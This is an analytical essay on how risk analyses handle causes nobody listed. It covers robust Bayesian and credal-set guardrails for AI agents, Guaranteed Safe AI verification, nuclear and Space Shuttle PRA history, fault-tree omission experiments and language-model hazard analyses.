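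Ordinary Bayesian updating scores each hypothesis separately and usually ends up with the single best one. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) instead choose posterior weights so that the weighted average of the hypotheses predicts best. If a coin is fair and the two available theories put heads at 40% and 60%, their method weights the theories equally and correctly predicts 50%. They want the remaining uncertainty to show that no single hypothesis explains the data.

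But the result is still an average over the listed hypotheses. For the machine, both hypotheses put the risk far too low, so the best average puts all the weight on B and gives a risk of 10 in a million. That estimate looks as certain as it would if B were true. The method can correct for hypotheses that are wrong in opposite directions, but not for a cause missing from all of them.

*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026), which also takes a prediction-oriented approach, warns that when a misspecified model is used outside the range of its data, the uncertainties from ordinary Bayesian updating are an unreliable basis for decisions. A guardrail would often be in this position when an AI agent takes new kinds of action.

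### Sets of probabilities

A reasoner can also decline to give a single probability. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with representing a belief by a set of probability distributions, which he called a credal set, and Peter Walley with building a general theory around such sets. The set gives each event a lowest and a highest probability. A cautious reasoner finds each action's worst expected result across the set and chooses the action for which that result is best. A cautious guardrail would therefore compare the highest probability of harm with its threshold. The shortlist of theories controlled by the parameter $\alpha$ already works much like this.

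In 1996 Walley proposed a simple way to get such an interval from a record. Start with many priors for the harm rate. Each has the weight of $s$ imaginary trials, but they disagree completely about how many of those trials ended in harm. After $k$ harms in $n$ real trials, the probability of harm on the next trial lies between

$$\frac{k}{n+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k+s}{n+s}$$

Walley suggested a value of 1 or 2 for $s$. With $s = 2$, the intervals are:

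| Record | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 trials, no harm | 0 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 trials, one harm | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 trials, no harm | 0 | 0.000002 |

A set of probabilities covers a missing mechanism only if the analysts make the set wide enough. Nobody has described the machine's mechanism, but after 1,000 clean trials the interval still contains the true rate of 1 in 1,000 because the priors allowed for any rate. If the analysts had built the set from hypotheses A and B alone, the interval would have run from 1 to 10 in a million and excluded the true rate.

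The problem with a wide set is that any guardrail would block a new kind of action. Such an action has no record, so its highest probability of harm is 1, as in the first row of the table. Even a limit of 1 in 100,000, which is lenient for a catastrophe, would require about 200,000 harmless trials of the same kind of action before the guardrail allowed the next one, and the guardrail would block those trials too.

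An intermediate width is possible. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* lists several methods for testing how sensitive a conclusion is to the model, and one of them mixes the model with a small share $\epsilon$ of some other distribution. If that other distribution can be anything, and the model puts the probability of harm at $p$, the highest probability of harm is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon$$

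With $\epsilon$ at 1 in 1,000, every action's highest probability of harm is at least 1 in 1,000. A guardrail with its limit set below that blocks every action. If the limit is higher, $\epsilon$ uses up part of it, nearly the same amount for every low-risk action. In effect, $\epsilon$ is a reserve for unlisted causes, based on the worst case for what they would do, and somebody still has to choose its size.

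Defenders of these sets can say that their width is useful information. A single probability of 50% might come from thousands of trials or from complete ignorance, and an interval shows which. An analyst can also make the set narrow where the evidence is good and wide where it is poor, so that the guardrail would block only actions about which people know little. The argument is convincing, but it depends on the analyst recognising where the evidence is poor. For example, an analyst who has never thought about water will draw a narrow interval for the generators.

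### A penalty on distance from the model

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, avoid drawing a sharp edge around the set. They call the hypotheses that scientists have reasons for "structured models" and assume that none of them may be right. The decision maker therefore considers every other distribution as well, but a distribution counts for less the further it is from the structured models. In the version that is easiest to calculate, the value of an action is

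$$\min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(p\,\|\,q)\Big\}$$

where $u$ is how good the outcome is, $Q$ is the set of structured models and $R$ is relative entropy. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more the decision maker fears misspecification.

The effect is simple when the only possible outcomes are harm, with a cost of $L$, and no harm. The decision maker takes the most alarming structured model and acts as if the log-odds of harm were higher by $L/\lambda$:

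| Highest probability in any structured model | Probability used if $L/\lambda = 5$ | Probability used if $L/\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 670 | 18% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 67 million | 1 in 450,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the machine, the middle column gives almost the right answer, even though no hypothesis includes the mechanism. The rule has an advantage for catastrophes because it raises the harm estimate above that of every listed hypothesis, which no form of averaging can do, and raises it more for worse harms.

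But the increase in log-odds is the same for every action with the same potential harm. So if two such actions have the same listed risk and only one triggers a hidden mechanism, the rule gives both the same adjusted risk. The rule also adds little to the probability of a harm that is nearly impossible under the structured models. When all of them put the probability at zero, any distribution that allows the harm gets an infinite penalty, so the rule never counts that harm.

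The value of $\lambda$ has to come from outside the theory. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) uses separate settings for a decision maker's fear of misspecification and their attitude to uncertainty among the listed models, but this only makes the choices clearer, not easier.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

An ordinary hypothesis has to give a probability for everything the agent might observe, so it is false if it is wrong about anything. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop an alternative called infra-Bayesianism in a series of forum posts. In their theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions that share some property, with everything else left open. The hypothesis is true if the world has that property. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result within the set.

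One such hypothesis might be that the machine causes harm in at most 1 in 100,000 dry operations, with no prediction about wet ones. In the worst case it allows, every wet operation causes harm, so an agent relying on the hypothesis would run the machine only in dry weather. This protects against the effect of rain even though nobody has described that effect.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) analyses hypotheses with a similar structure. Each one recommends a single action in each situation. If the agent takes that action, its immediate reward $r$ and the value $f$ of the situation it reaches next satisfy

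$$\mathbb{E}[f + r] \ge c$$

for some constant $c$. The hypothesis leaves the results of all other actions completely open.

Such a theory does not have to describe the whole world, so the hypothesis space is much more likely to contain a true one. Bengio and colleagues similarly ask for safety bounds that need only partial explanations. However, this approach still assumes realizability. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* measures its learner against the worst-case value of "the true hypothesis", so one of the hypotheses still has to be true about the things it covers.

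The protection also depends on what the hypotheses leave open. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold several hypotheses with different weights and average their worst cases. Suppose it gives 1% to the hypothesis that covers only dry weather and 99% to hypothesis B, which puts the rate of harm at 1 in 100,000 in all weather. Its estimate for a wet operation is then about 1%, far above B's figure but only a tenth of the true risk in the earlier example, where one wet operation in ten caused harm. If the agent gave all its weight to B, its estimate would be 1 in 100,000, and the theory would offer no protection.

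*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims that infra-Bayesian agents have an advantage over standard ones. But guarantees about learning are less useful against catastrophes. Like Solomonoff's theorem, a regret bound limits only the total loss over many rounds relative to some standard, so it does not rule out a fatal mistake in an early round.

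### World models that allow a range of behaviours

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies sets of possibilities to AI safety. It proposes a world model that describes the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proposed model would include both ordinary probabilities and what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has good grounds for a probability.

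One way to include Knightian uncertainty in a model is nondeterminism, which means allowing several possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for modelling people, since no model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable to humans. The verifier then has to prove that the system is safe for every behaviour the model allows.

For the nuclear plant, the model might allow each generator to fail at any time, without assigning probabilities. The verifier would then have to consider both failing together. This covers the flood even though the model doesn't represent water, because it includes the flood's effect on the generators. But a plant that needs at least one of the two generators would fail this test. The designers would have to add another source of power or assume that at most one generator fails at a time, which would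 let the plant pass but exclude the flood again.

Even the wide version covers only effects on things in the model, so it would miss a flood's pollution of drinking water if the model left out drinking water. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to include all potential effects that matter to the specification, which amounts to requiring completeness where it matters most.

The top level of their scale of world models requires no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A missing mechanism could not invalidate a proof that it does. They think this might work for a system's sensors but not for social phenomena, and few actions with real effects on people would meet this standard.

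Much of the work since 2024 has addressed the underlying mathematics. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple was working when the proposal appeared, helped fund *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* cites Dalrymple for examples of situations where single probabilities are not enough. These papers study simplified decision problems and do not show how to build a world model for an AI agent acting in the real world.

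Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough for such plans to work, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The argument is reasonable for deliberate plans but weaker for accidents, because an agent can trigger a hidden mechanism without being able to predict it.

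They also reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit. A model shows what its authors included, but readers have to think for themselves of what the authors left out, and may have the same gaps in knowledge.

Finally, they say that a guarantee should allow for errors in the model. As a simple example, they suppose that the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. A system that the verifier has proved safe is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

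$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

The figure for 1,000 steps is 99.9% if $\epsilon$ is 1 in a million, but only 37% if $\epsilon$ is 1 in 1,000. The verifier provides no evidence about which value is right, because it does not check the model against the world. That evidence would have to come from how often similar models have left out something important.

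## How much past risk came from causes left out of the analysis

Allowing for missing causes requires an estimate of how much risk they usually carry, and people disagree about whether past systems provide a basis for one. Everett and Dezfuli, who would set aside a numerical allowance for this risk, think that experience with similar systems does. Engineers who rely on safety margins doubt that a figure from one kind of system applies to a new one. The Scientist AI researchers would expect a wider hypothesis space to reduce the share of risk left out. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear reactors and spacecraft.

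A system can fail more often than its analysts predicted even if their list of causes was complete. Analysts who leave out a flood in the basement where the generators are kept, knowingly or not, have omitted a cause. If they include the flood but estimate that it happens once in a million years when it really happens once in 10,000, they have underestimated its frequency. An underestimate doesn't support the argument that analyses miss causes, because better data could have corrected the number. Omissions and underestimates can be hard to tell apart even decades later, as with the Castle Bravo test.

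### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst reactor accident it considered could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around 1 in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

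The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) replaced the poll with event trees and fault trees. It involved 60 people and took three years. The team considered two broad routes to a melted core: a loss of cooling water, and a transient, meaning a disturbance that forces the reactor to shut down. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the study's estimate as one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The study allowed for an error of a factor of 5 in either direction, or a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

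There was little experience to check this against. Commercial reactors of the types in the study had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. The chance of such a record was 99% at the estimated rate, and would still have been 82% at a rate 20 times higher.

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, accepted that no event tree or fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. They asked whether the study had missed anything significant, meaning anything that would at least double the overall risk.

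The seven members disagreed. Some had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Others argued that if the study had missed a major kind of accident, partial versions of it should have begun to appear in several hundred reactor-years of experience. They saw none, except perhaps a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and concluded that unlisted accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor but not by ten. One member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether anyone could confidently put the total risk from known and unknown accidents well below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

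The group was more definite about the error bounds, which it considered greatly understated. Many of its reasons concern underestimation. One example is the chance that three neighbouring control rods all fail to enter a boiling-water reactor. The study's authors calculated $10^{-12}$ if the rods fail independently, and $10^{-6}$ if one failure in 100 affects them all. They then took the geometric mean:

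$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

An ordinary average would have been about 500 times as high. The study included shared causes, so nothing was missing from its list, but the number it used was almost arbitrary.

Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed. This is closer to a completeness problem, because when analysts wrongly dismiss a cause as negligible, the total risk estimate omits almost all of the risk from that cause.

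The NRC accepted the review and told its staff to use PRA cautiously. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history on the agency's blog, says an accident revived interest in PRA two months later.

### What the analysts had missed

In March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. According to the NRC history, WASH-1400 had covered both small losses of coolant and operator error. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC paid too little attention to these risks.

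Benjamin and colleagues nevertheless say the study had not properly covered the accident. They say the core melted mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor that WASH-1400 left out when it estimated how often emergency cooling water would fail to arrive.

Both accounts can be right, because analysts had listed the sequence of events but missed one of the reasons it was likely. The same is true of many underestimates if their causes are described in enough detail. For example, an estimate of a pump's failure rate may be too low because nobody thought of one way the pump can fail. Three Mile Island therefore only partly supports the completeness argument, since analysts could have assigned operator error a higher probability without knowing anything about the displays.

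The 1986 Chernobyl accident is a clearer case of an omitted cause. Benjamin and colleagues blame errors of commission, meaning harmful actions rather than forgotten steps, which risk analyses of the time did not cover. But WASH-1400 considered only two types of reactor in use in the United States, and Chernobyl's was a different, Soviet type. The accident is therefore evidence about risk analysis in general, but only weak evidence about whether that study's list was complete.

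In March 2011, an earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. Benjamin and colleagues class this as a known risk. They concede that some people would call the risk underappreciated, but reply that a single accident of this type might have been a very rare event.

That classification seems right, since floods and the loss of all power were familiar dangers rather than mechanisms nobody had imagined. If a plant's analysts included tsunamis but underestimated how often high waves occur, they underestimated the risk. If they studied only failures inside the plant, they left tsunamis out of scope.

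Benjamin and colleagues attribute two of the three accidents to unknown or underappreciated causes. At most one, and quite possibly none, came from a mechanism that nobody had recognised.

### Predicted and observed core melts

Benjamin and colleagues compare the three accidents with about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, which gives one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the WASH-1400 estimate. They add that the first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, so the risk may at first have been ten times the estimate.

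These ratios are very uncertain because there have been so few accidents, and they depend on what one counts. The table uses 15,000 reactor-years throughout and gives the standard 95% interval for a count of independent rare events.

| What counts | Number | Reactor-years per event | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 3 | 5,000 | 1,700 to 24,000 |
| Melted reactors | 5 | 3,000 | 1,300 to 9,200 |
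| Accidents, without Chernobyl | 2 | 7,500 | 2,100 to 62,000 |
| Fukushima alone | 1 | 15,000 | 2,700 to 590,000 |

The estimate of one in 20,000 falls outside the interval only if each melted reactor is counted separately, which is doubtful because the three reactors at Fukushima melted after the same tsunami. (Leaving out Chernobyl should also mean leaving out the reactor-years of similar Soviet plants, which would raise that row's rate somewhat.) Benjamin and colleagues note that Fukushima alone gives a rate close to the WASH-1400 estimate, and take this as a sign that the study was about right on known risks. But the interval in the last row is so wide that almost any estimate would have agreed with it.

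The factor of four also depends on using the study's median. WASH-1400 reported medians of log-normal distributions, and Lewis and colleagues note that some readers mistook them for means. If the factor of 5 marks the 5th and 95th percentiles, then

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 1.6, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln 5}{1.645} \approx 0.98$$

The mean is then about one core melt in 12,400 reactor-years, so the expected number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is 1.2. The actual number was 2.5 times that. The factor of ten comes from ending the count soon after the second accident, which makes the rate look high. A count that ended just before Three Mile Island would have included no accidents.

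The nuclear industry thought that WASH-1400 had instead overestimated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and at most 4 times too low, though it also says the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. If the mean was 12 times too high, the true rate would be about one core melt in 150,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of accidents worldwide would have been 0.1 by the time three had occurred.

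*WASH-1400* (1981), an article in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, concludes that the core-melt estimate could not be too low. It considers three sets of operating experience: US commercial reactors, similar reactors worldwide, and the worldwide set plus the US Navy's reactors. The choice of set matters a great deal because, in 1978, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years and the Navy's for about 2,000, and Lewis and colleagues doubted that the naval record applied. The number of accidents was also unsettled in 1981, because engineers had not yet looked inside the reactor at Three Mile Island to see how much fuel had melted.

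### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. That is one loss in about 68 flights. According to a press report reproduced on the website collectSPACE, managers in the early years put the risk at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Benjamin and colleagues include two early analyses, in which Wiggins estimated a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and Weatherwax estimated 1 in 35.

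The highest of these estimates is almost 3,000 times the lowest, for the same vehicle. Missing causes can hardly explain this gap, because the people who gave the higher estimates did not know what would destroy Challenger and Columbia either. Much of the managers' optimism probably came from underestimating known risks.

After 30 years of flights, NASA recalculated the risk of the early ones. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) adjusted the latest Shuttle PRA to match the design at the time of each key flight. Benjamin and colleagues give the result for the first flight as 1 in 12, but the press report gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger.

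These figures may be somewhat too high. The first 24 flights all succeeded, which had only a 7% chance of happening at the rates in the press report and a 12% chance at a risk of 1 in 12 per flight. Neither chance is low enough to rule the estimates out, but analysts who know about an accident may well exaggerate how likely it was beforehand.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated how much of the early risk came from causes that analysts had missed or underrated. In the recalculated PRA, they replaced the early probabilities of debris strikes during ascent and catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor with the much lower ones for the late Shuttle, as if neither accident had happened. This lowered the risk of the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. The full risk was about five times the reduced risk just before the Challenger flight, and about three times the reduced risk before the 87th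 flight.

Everett and Dezfuli cite the same comparison as evidence that the Shuttle's PRA at first found only a small fraction of the risk. But the lower figures come from a reconstruction of what a detailed PRA would have found, not from a PRA done at the time. The reconstruction also includes both causes, with low probabilities. The factor of five therefore combines omission with underestimation, and Benjamin and colleagues do not separate them.

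In the Challenger accident, hot gas leaked past a seal in a booster and struck the external fuel tank, which ruptured. In the Columbia accident, foam from the tank punctured the edge of a wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. Everett and Dezfuli explain that PRAs tend to miss such accidents because the accidents involve parts that engineers never meant to affect each other. This is a real weakness of a method that starts from how a system is supposed to work. But NASA had seen both damaged seals and foam strikes on earlier flights, and Benjamin and colleagues call both scenarios "underappreciated". The early analyses lacked either the route from a leak or a piece of foam to the loss of the vehicle, or a realistic probability for it.

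A change to the foam in the late 1990s is probably a better example of a cause that nobody had listed. To comply with a workplace-safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon when applying foam to the tank. Debris strikes unexpectedly increased, and by the later estimate the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. The 1981 analysts could not have included this cause because it did not exist until NASA changed the process.

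Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. It fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents, and ended at just over a tenth of its starting level. Everett and Dezfuli's reserve for unknown causes would have shrunk with each early success, even though the actual risk stayed about the same.

Hamlin describes how NASA responded to the Columbia accident by adding inspection and repair in orbit, and a way to rescue the crew. These measures reduced the risk from damage by foam, and also by tiny meteoroids and orbital debris. Fixing one cause can thus protect against others, including some that nobody has listed, much as defence in depth does.

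### Whether the share carries over

Benjamin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other systems. The table gives their ratio of total risk to risk from known causes early in each system's life.

| System | Total risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | about 10 |
| Reactors at the time of WASH-1400 | 4 to 10 |
| Space Shuttle before Challenger | about 5 |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
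| Delta rocket | about 1 |

In Everett and Dezfuli's terms, the completeness factor ranges from 0.1 to 1. The NRC's factor of ten for its lightest reviews would be just large enough to cover even the Soviet rockets.

Benjamin and colleagues think the differences are partly predictable. Soviet engineers developed the Molniya and Soyuz under extreme time pressure. Delta's designers started with the older Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the unreliable parts. For a new system, Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin of one, two, four or up to nine times the known risk, depending on factors such as time pressure, new technology and how managers treat safety.

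This is a sensible way to start, but each recommendation rests on data from only about one system. Benjamin and colleagues also cite the Delta figures to support a margin equal to the known risk, but those figures imply almost no margin.

Benjamin and colleagues infer the known risk for rockets from how far the failure rate fell over the years. This measures how much a rocket improved, and nobody compared the failures with a list of causes written before the first launch. If engineers had listed a valve as a danger and later learned to build it better, the improvement would also count as the removal of an unknown or underappreciated risk. Benjamin and colleagues make a similar assumption about aircraft and electrical power equipment, where early failure rates were up to 12 times the later ones. They attribute a factor of two to better technology and the remaining factor of six to unknown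 and underappreciated causes.

The tenfold range of such a ratio is a fair reason to doubt that it transfers to a new kind of system. Defenders of a reserve can answer that an ordinary PRA assumes nothing is missing, and only Delta's record supports that assumption. Human teams wrote all the analyses, so we can't tell from these records whether a much wider hypothesis space would reduce the omitted share.

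### Causes that never did any harm

People are more likely to study a programme if it has had an accident, which biases the record. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that unlisted causes destroy one vehicle in every 1,000 flights, and that many programmes each make 135 flights. Only 13% of the programmes will lose a vehicle this way. Those programmes will average about one such loss in 126 flights, so a historian who studied only them would overstate the risk about eightfold. The Shuttle became a standard example of an incomplete analysis largely because of its two accidents.

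There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because analysts count a cause only after it has done harm, as with Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Hamlin's recalculation has this limit too, because the PRA she used could include only causes known by then.

On average, the number of accidents gives the right total risk from unlisted causes, even if most of those causes never do any harm. This works only if analysts count every comparable programme, including those without accidents, and keep the original list of causes for comparison.

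### What data would settle the question

To measure how much past risk came from omitted causes, investigators would need lists of causes and their estimated frequencies that analysts finalized before a system began operating. They would also need the full operating record of every similar system and a rule, agreed in advance, for deciding whether an accident's cause was on the list. Without such a rule, people could argue indefinitely about whether the causes of accidents like Three Mile Island had been omitted.

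Reactor core melts are too rare to show soon what share of them come from unlisted causes. Thirteen core melts would usually be enough to tell whether that share is a fifth or a half. Six or more of the 13 would have unlisted causes only 3% of the time if the true share were a fifth, but 71% of the time if it were half. At one core melt per 5,000 reactor-years, 13 would take 65,000 reactor-years, more than four times the experience available to Benjamin and colleagues. Lewis and colleagues recommended analysing the precursors of accidents as they appear. Precursors are more common than core melts, though the share with unlisted causes may differ.

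Rockets offer a better chance to measure what share of failures came from omitted causes. Benjamin and colleagues cite 390 failures in 4,378 launch attempts worldwide between 1957 and 1999. If engineers' pre-launch failure analyses survive, comparing them with the accident investigators' findings would give an omitted share for each family of rockets, with underestimated causes counted separately. If those shares differed as widely as the ratios for Soyuz and Delta do, it would be hard to justify applying any of them to a reactor, or to a kind of system that nobody has operated before.

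## Whether people or AI systems notice that a list of causes is incomplete

An omitted cause is much less dangerous if someone notices the omission before an accident, but people disagree about how likely that is. The NRC expects engineers to miss some gaps, and posterior predictive checks miss any mechanism that has left no trace in the data. The Scientist AI researchers hope that a more capable predictor, with an Explainer to propose causes, would notice more. There is fairly good evidence on how well people notice missing causes, but much less on AI systems.

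### A car that will not start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when a fault tree is missing branches. Their tree listed reasons a car might not start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems".

College students imagined 100 trips delayed because the car would not start and estimated how many of the delays each branch would account for. One group saw the full tree, and two others saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. Everyone was told in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

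With the full tree, students assigned a total of 46.8% to the starting system, ignition, mischief and "all other problems". When the first three branches were removed, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8% if students had noticed the gap, but they gave it only 14.0%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures for both groups. The column for people who overlook the gap is an added calculation that removes the missing branches from the full-tree answers and scales the rest up to 100%.

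| Group and missing branches | "Other" if people overlook the gap | "Other" in their answers | "Other" if they fully adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students; battery, fuel, engine | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students answered almost exactly as if the missing branches did not exist. Scaling up the remaining branches proportionally gives 43.2% for the battery, 31.6% for fuel and 12.4% for the engine, and the students' answers were 43.2%, 30.9% and 11.6%. Applying Bayes' rule with a hypothesis missing also scales up the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses proportionally.

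Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to account for the missing causes, while students with the same tree made about 4% of it. But there were few mechanics, and they still gave "other" less than half the share it should have had.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Omitting causes from a PRA lowers its estimate of the total risk in the same way, but these people could have allowed for causes the tree didn't show.

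The "correct" figures come from other people's answers, not repair records, so the experiment shows that people are inconsistent but doesn't measure how wrong they are about cars. It is also an easy case, because the mechanics knew that ignition systems fail and only needed to remember it. Noticing a missing cause that nobody has heard of must be harder.

### Why people overlook missing branches

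The original explanation was that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and that "all other problems" brings few to mind. Slovic and colleagues quote an older study of people living on flood plains, which attributed poor flood control partly to the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred".

Another possibility is that the categories are ambiguous, so someone who thinks of a corroded cable files it under "battery" when the starting-system branch is missing. Or people may trust the tree, assuming that whoever drew it included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, separated these explanations by varying the credibility of the tree's supposed source and observing how people generated and sorted causes. Availability was a broad problem and ambiguity added to it,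 but none of the shortfall came from trust in the tree. Better warnings about a list's author are therefore unlikely to help much.

People may also start by dividing the probability equally among the categories they see and then adjust, in which case the number of categories affects their answer. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four earlier studies of this effect with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed it, though it was weaker than in the originals. Espinosa (2025), summarizing the replication in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, counts one effect consistent with the original, seven smaller ones and two indistinguishable from zero.

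This cannot fully explain the car experiment. An equal split over four categories gives "other" 25%, and full adjustment gives it 46.8%. A compromise would lie between those figures, but the first group of students gave "other" 14%.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the bias persists when people give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. Analysts who put intervals around their estimates may therefore still fail to allow for what their categories omit.

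In experiments with pruned trees, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. People who came up with more reasons for a failure also gave "other" a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. Finding many reasons was hard, and people with little knowledge of the subject apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed, while people with more knowledge relied on the reasons themselves. Searching for missing hazards could therefore make an inexperienced team more confident in its original list.

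### Hazard analyses written by language models

A language model might help find missing hazards because it does not depend on what a few people happen to remember in a meeting. Researchers have tried this with two common methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if each part departed from the plan, for example if a pipe carried too little water. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from the losses people want to avoid and work back to the conditions that could cause them. They then examine everything meant to keep the system safe, which may include human supervisors and government rules as well as machinery.

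STPA takes a lot of expert labour (*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, 2025). Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues therefore offer free software that uses language models for parts of the work (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025).

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain of having found every significant risk. That is probably right, but a systematic method does not provide that certainty either. For example, analysts who leave a nearby river out of their diagram of a plant can follow every step of the method and still miss the risk of flooding.

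The results with language models are mixed. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* used ChatGPT for STPA on a car's automatic emergency brake and on a system that manages electricity demand. It concludes that ChatGPT may be too unreliable to use without people, but could outperform human experts with careful design. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a related method on their own. They found weaknesses in both models' answers, though ChatGPT's were generally more comprehensive. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) recommends work on prompts, specialised training and reasoning to make the models' HAZOP results more reliable.

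The most direct evidence on missing hazards comes from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. Its researchers gave a language model a structured procedure and a way to look up relevant documents. On a limited manufacturing example, this produced better hazard lists than an off-the-shelf model and took less of the experts' time than a traditional workshop, but the lists were less complete than those the experts made alone. This suggests that training on a wide range of text is not enough to make a model's hazard list complete, but it is one small case, and results from one model are weak evidence about later ones.

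Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, used 60 scenarios with physical sensor readings to test whether five models would recognise a danger that no single rule covers. When one reading exceeded its limit, the models scored between 0.975 and 1.000. When several readings were high but each was below its own limit, they consistently gave no precautionary warning. Iqbal describes the scores for these scenarios as near zero, though on one measure they ranged up to 0.592. The models, which included ChatGPT-4o and a small version of Llama, were well behind the frontier when he published. The failure still matters because unlisted accidents often involve combinations of things that look acceptable separately.

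Most of this research consists of case studies. For instance, *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) examines a single portable system for producing water. *SAFARI* (2026) criticizes earlier work for relying on case studies, and tests several frontier models against real hazard analyses from industry. The models must identify hazards and rate how severe each one is, how often people are exposed to it and how well they could control it. Real analyses are a better standard than examples written for a paper, but the experts who made them may also have missed hazards.

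### Hazards that both lists miss

Suppose, as an invented example, that experts list 80 hazards for a plant and a language model lists 90. Of the model's 90, 54 are also on the experts' list. The model's recall, the share of the experts' hazards that it found, is then

$$\frac{54}{80} = 67.5\%$$

Hazards that the experts missed do not affect this figure, so even a model with 100% recall might have missed all the same hazards. Scoring the model's other 36 entries as mistakes would be worse, because any valid hazard that the experts overlooked would count as an error, and finding such hazards is the main reason to use the model.

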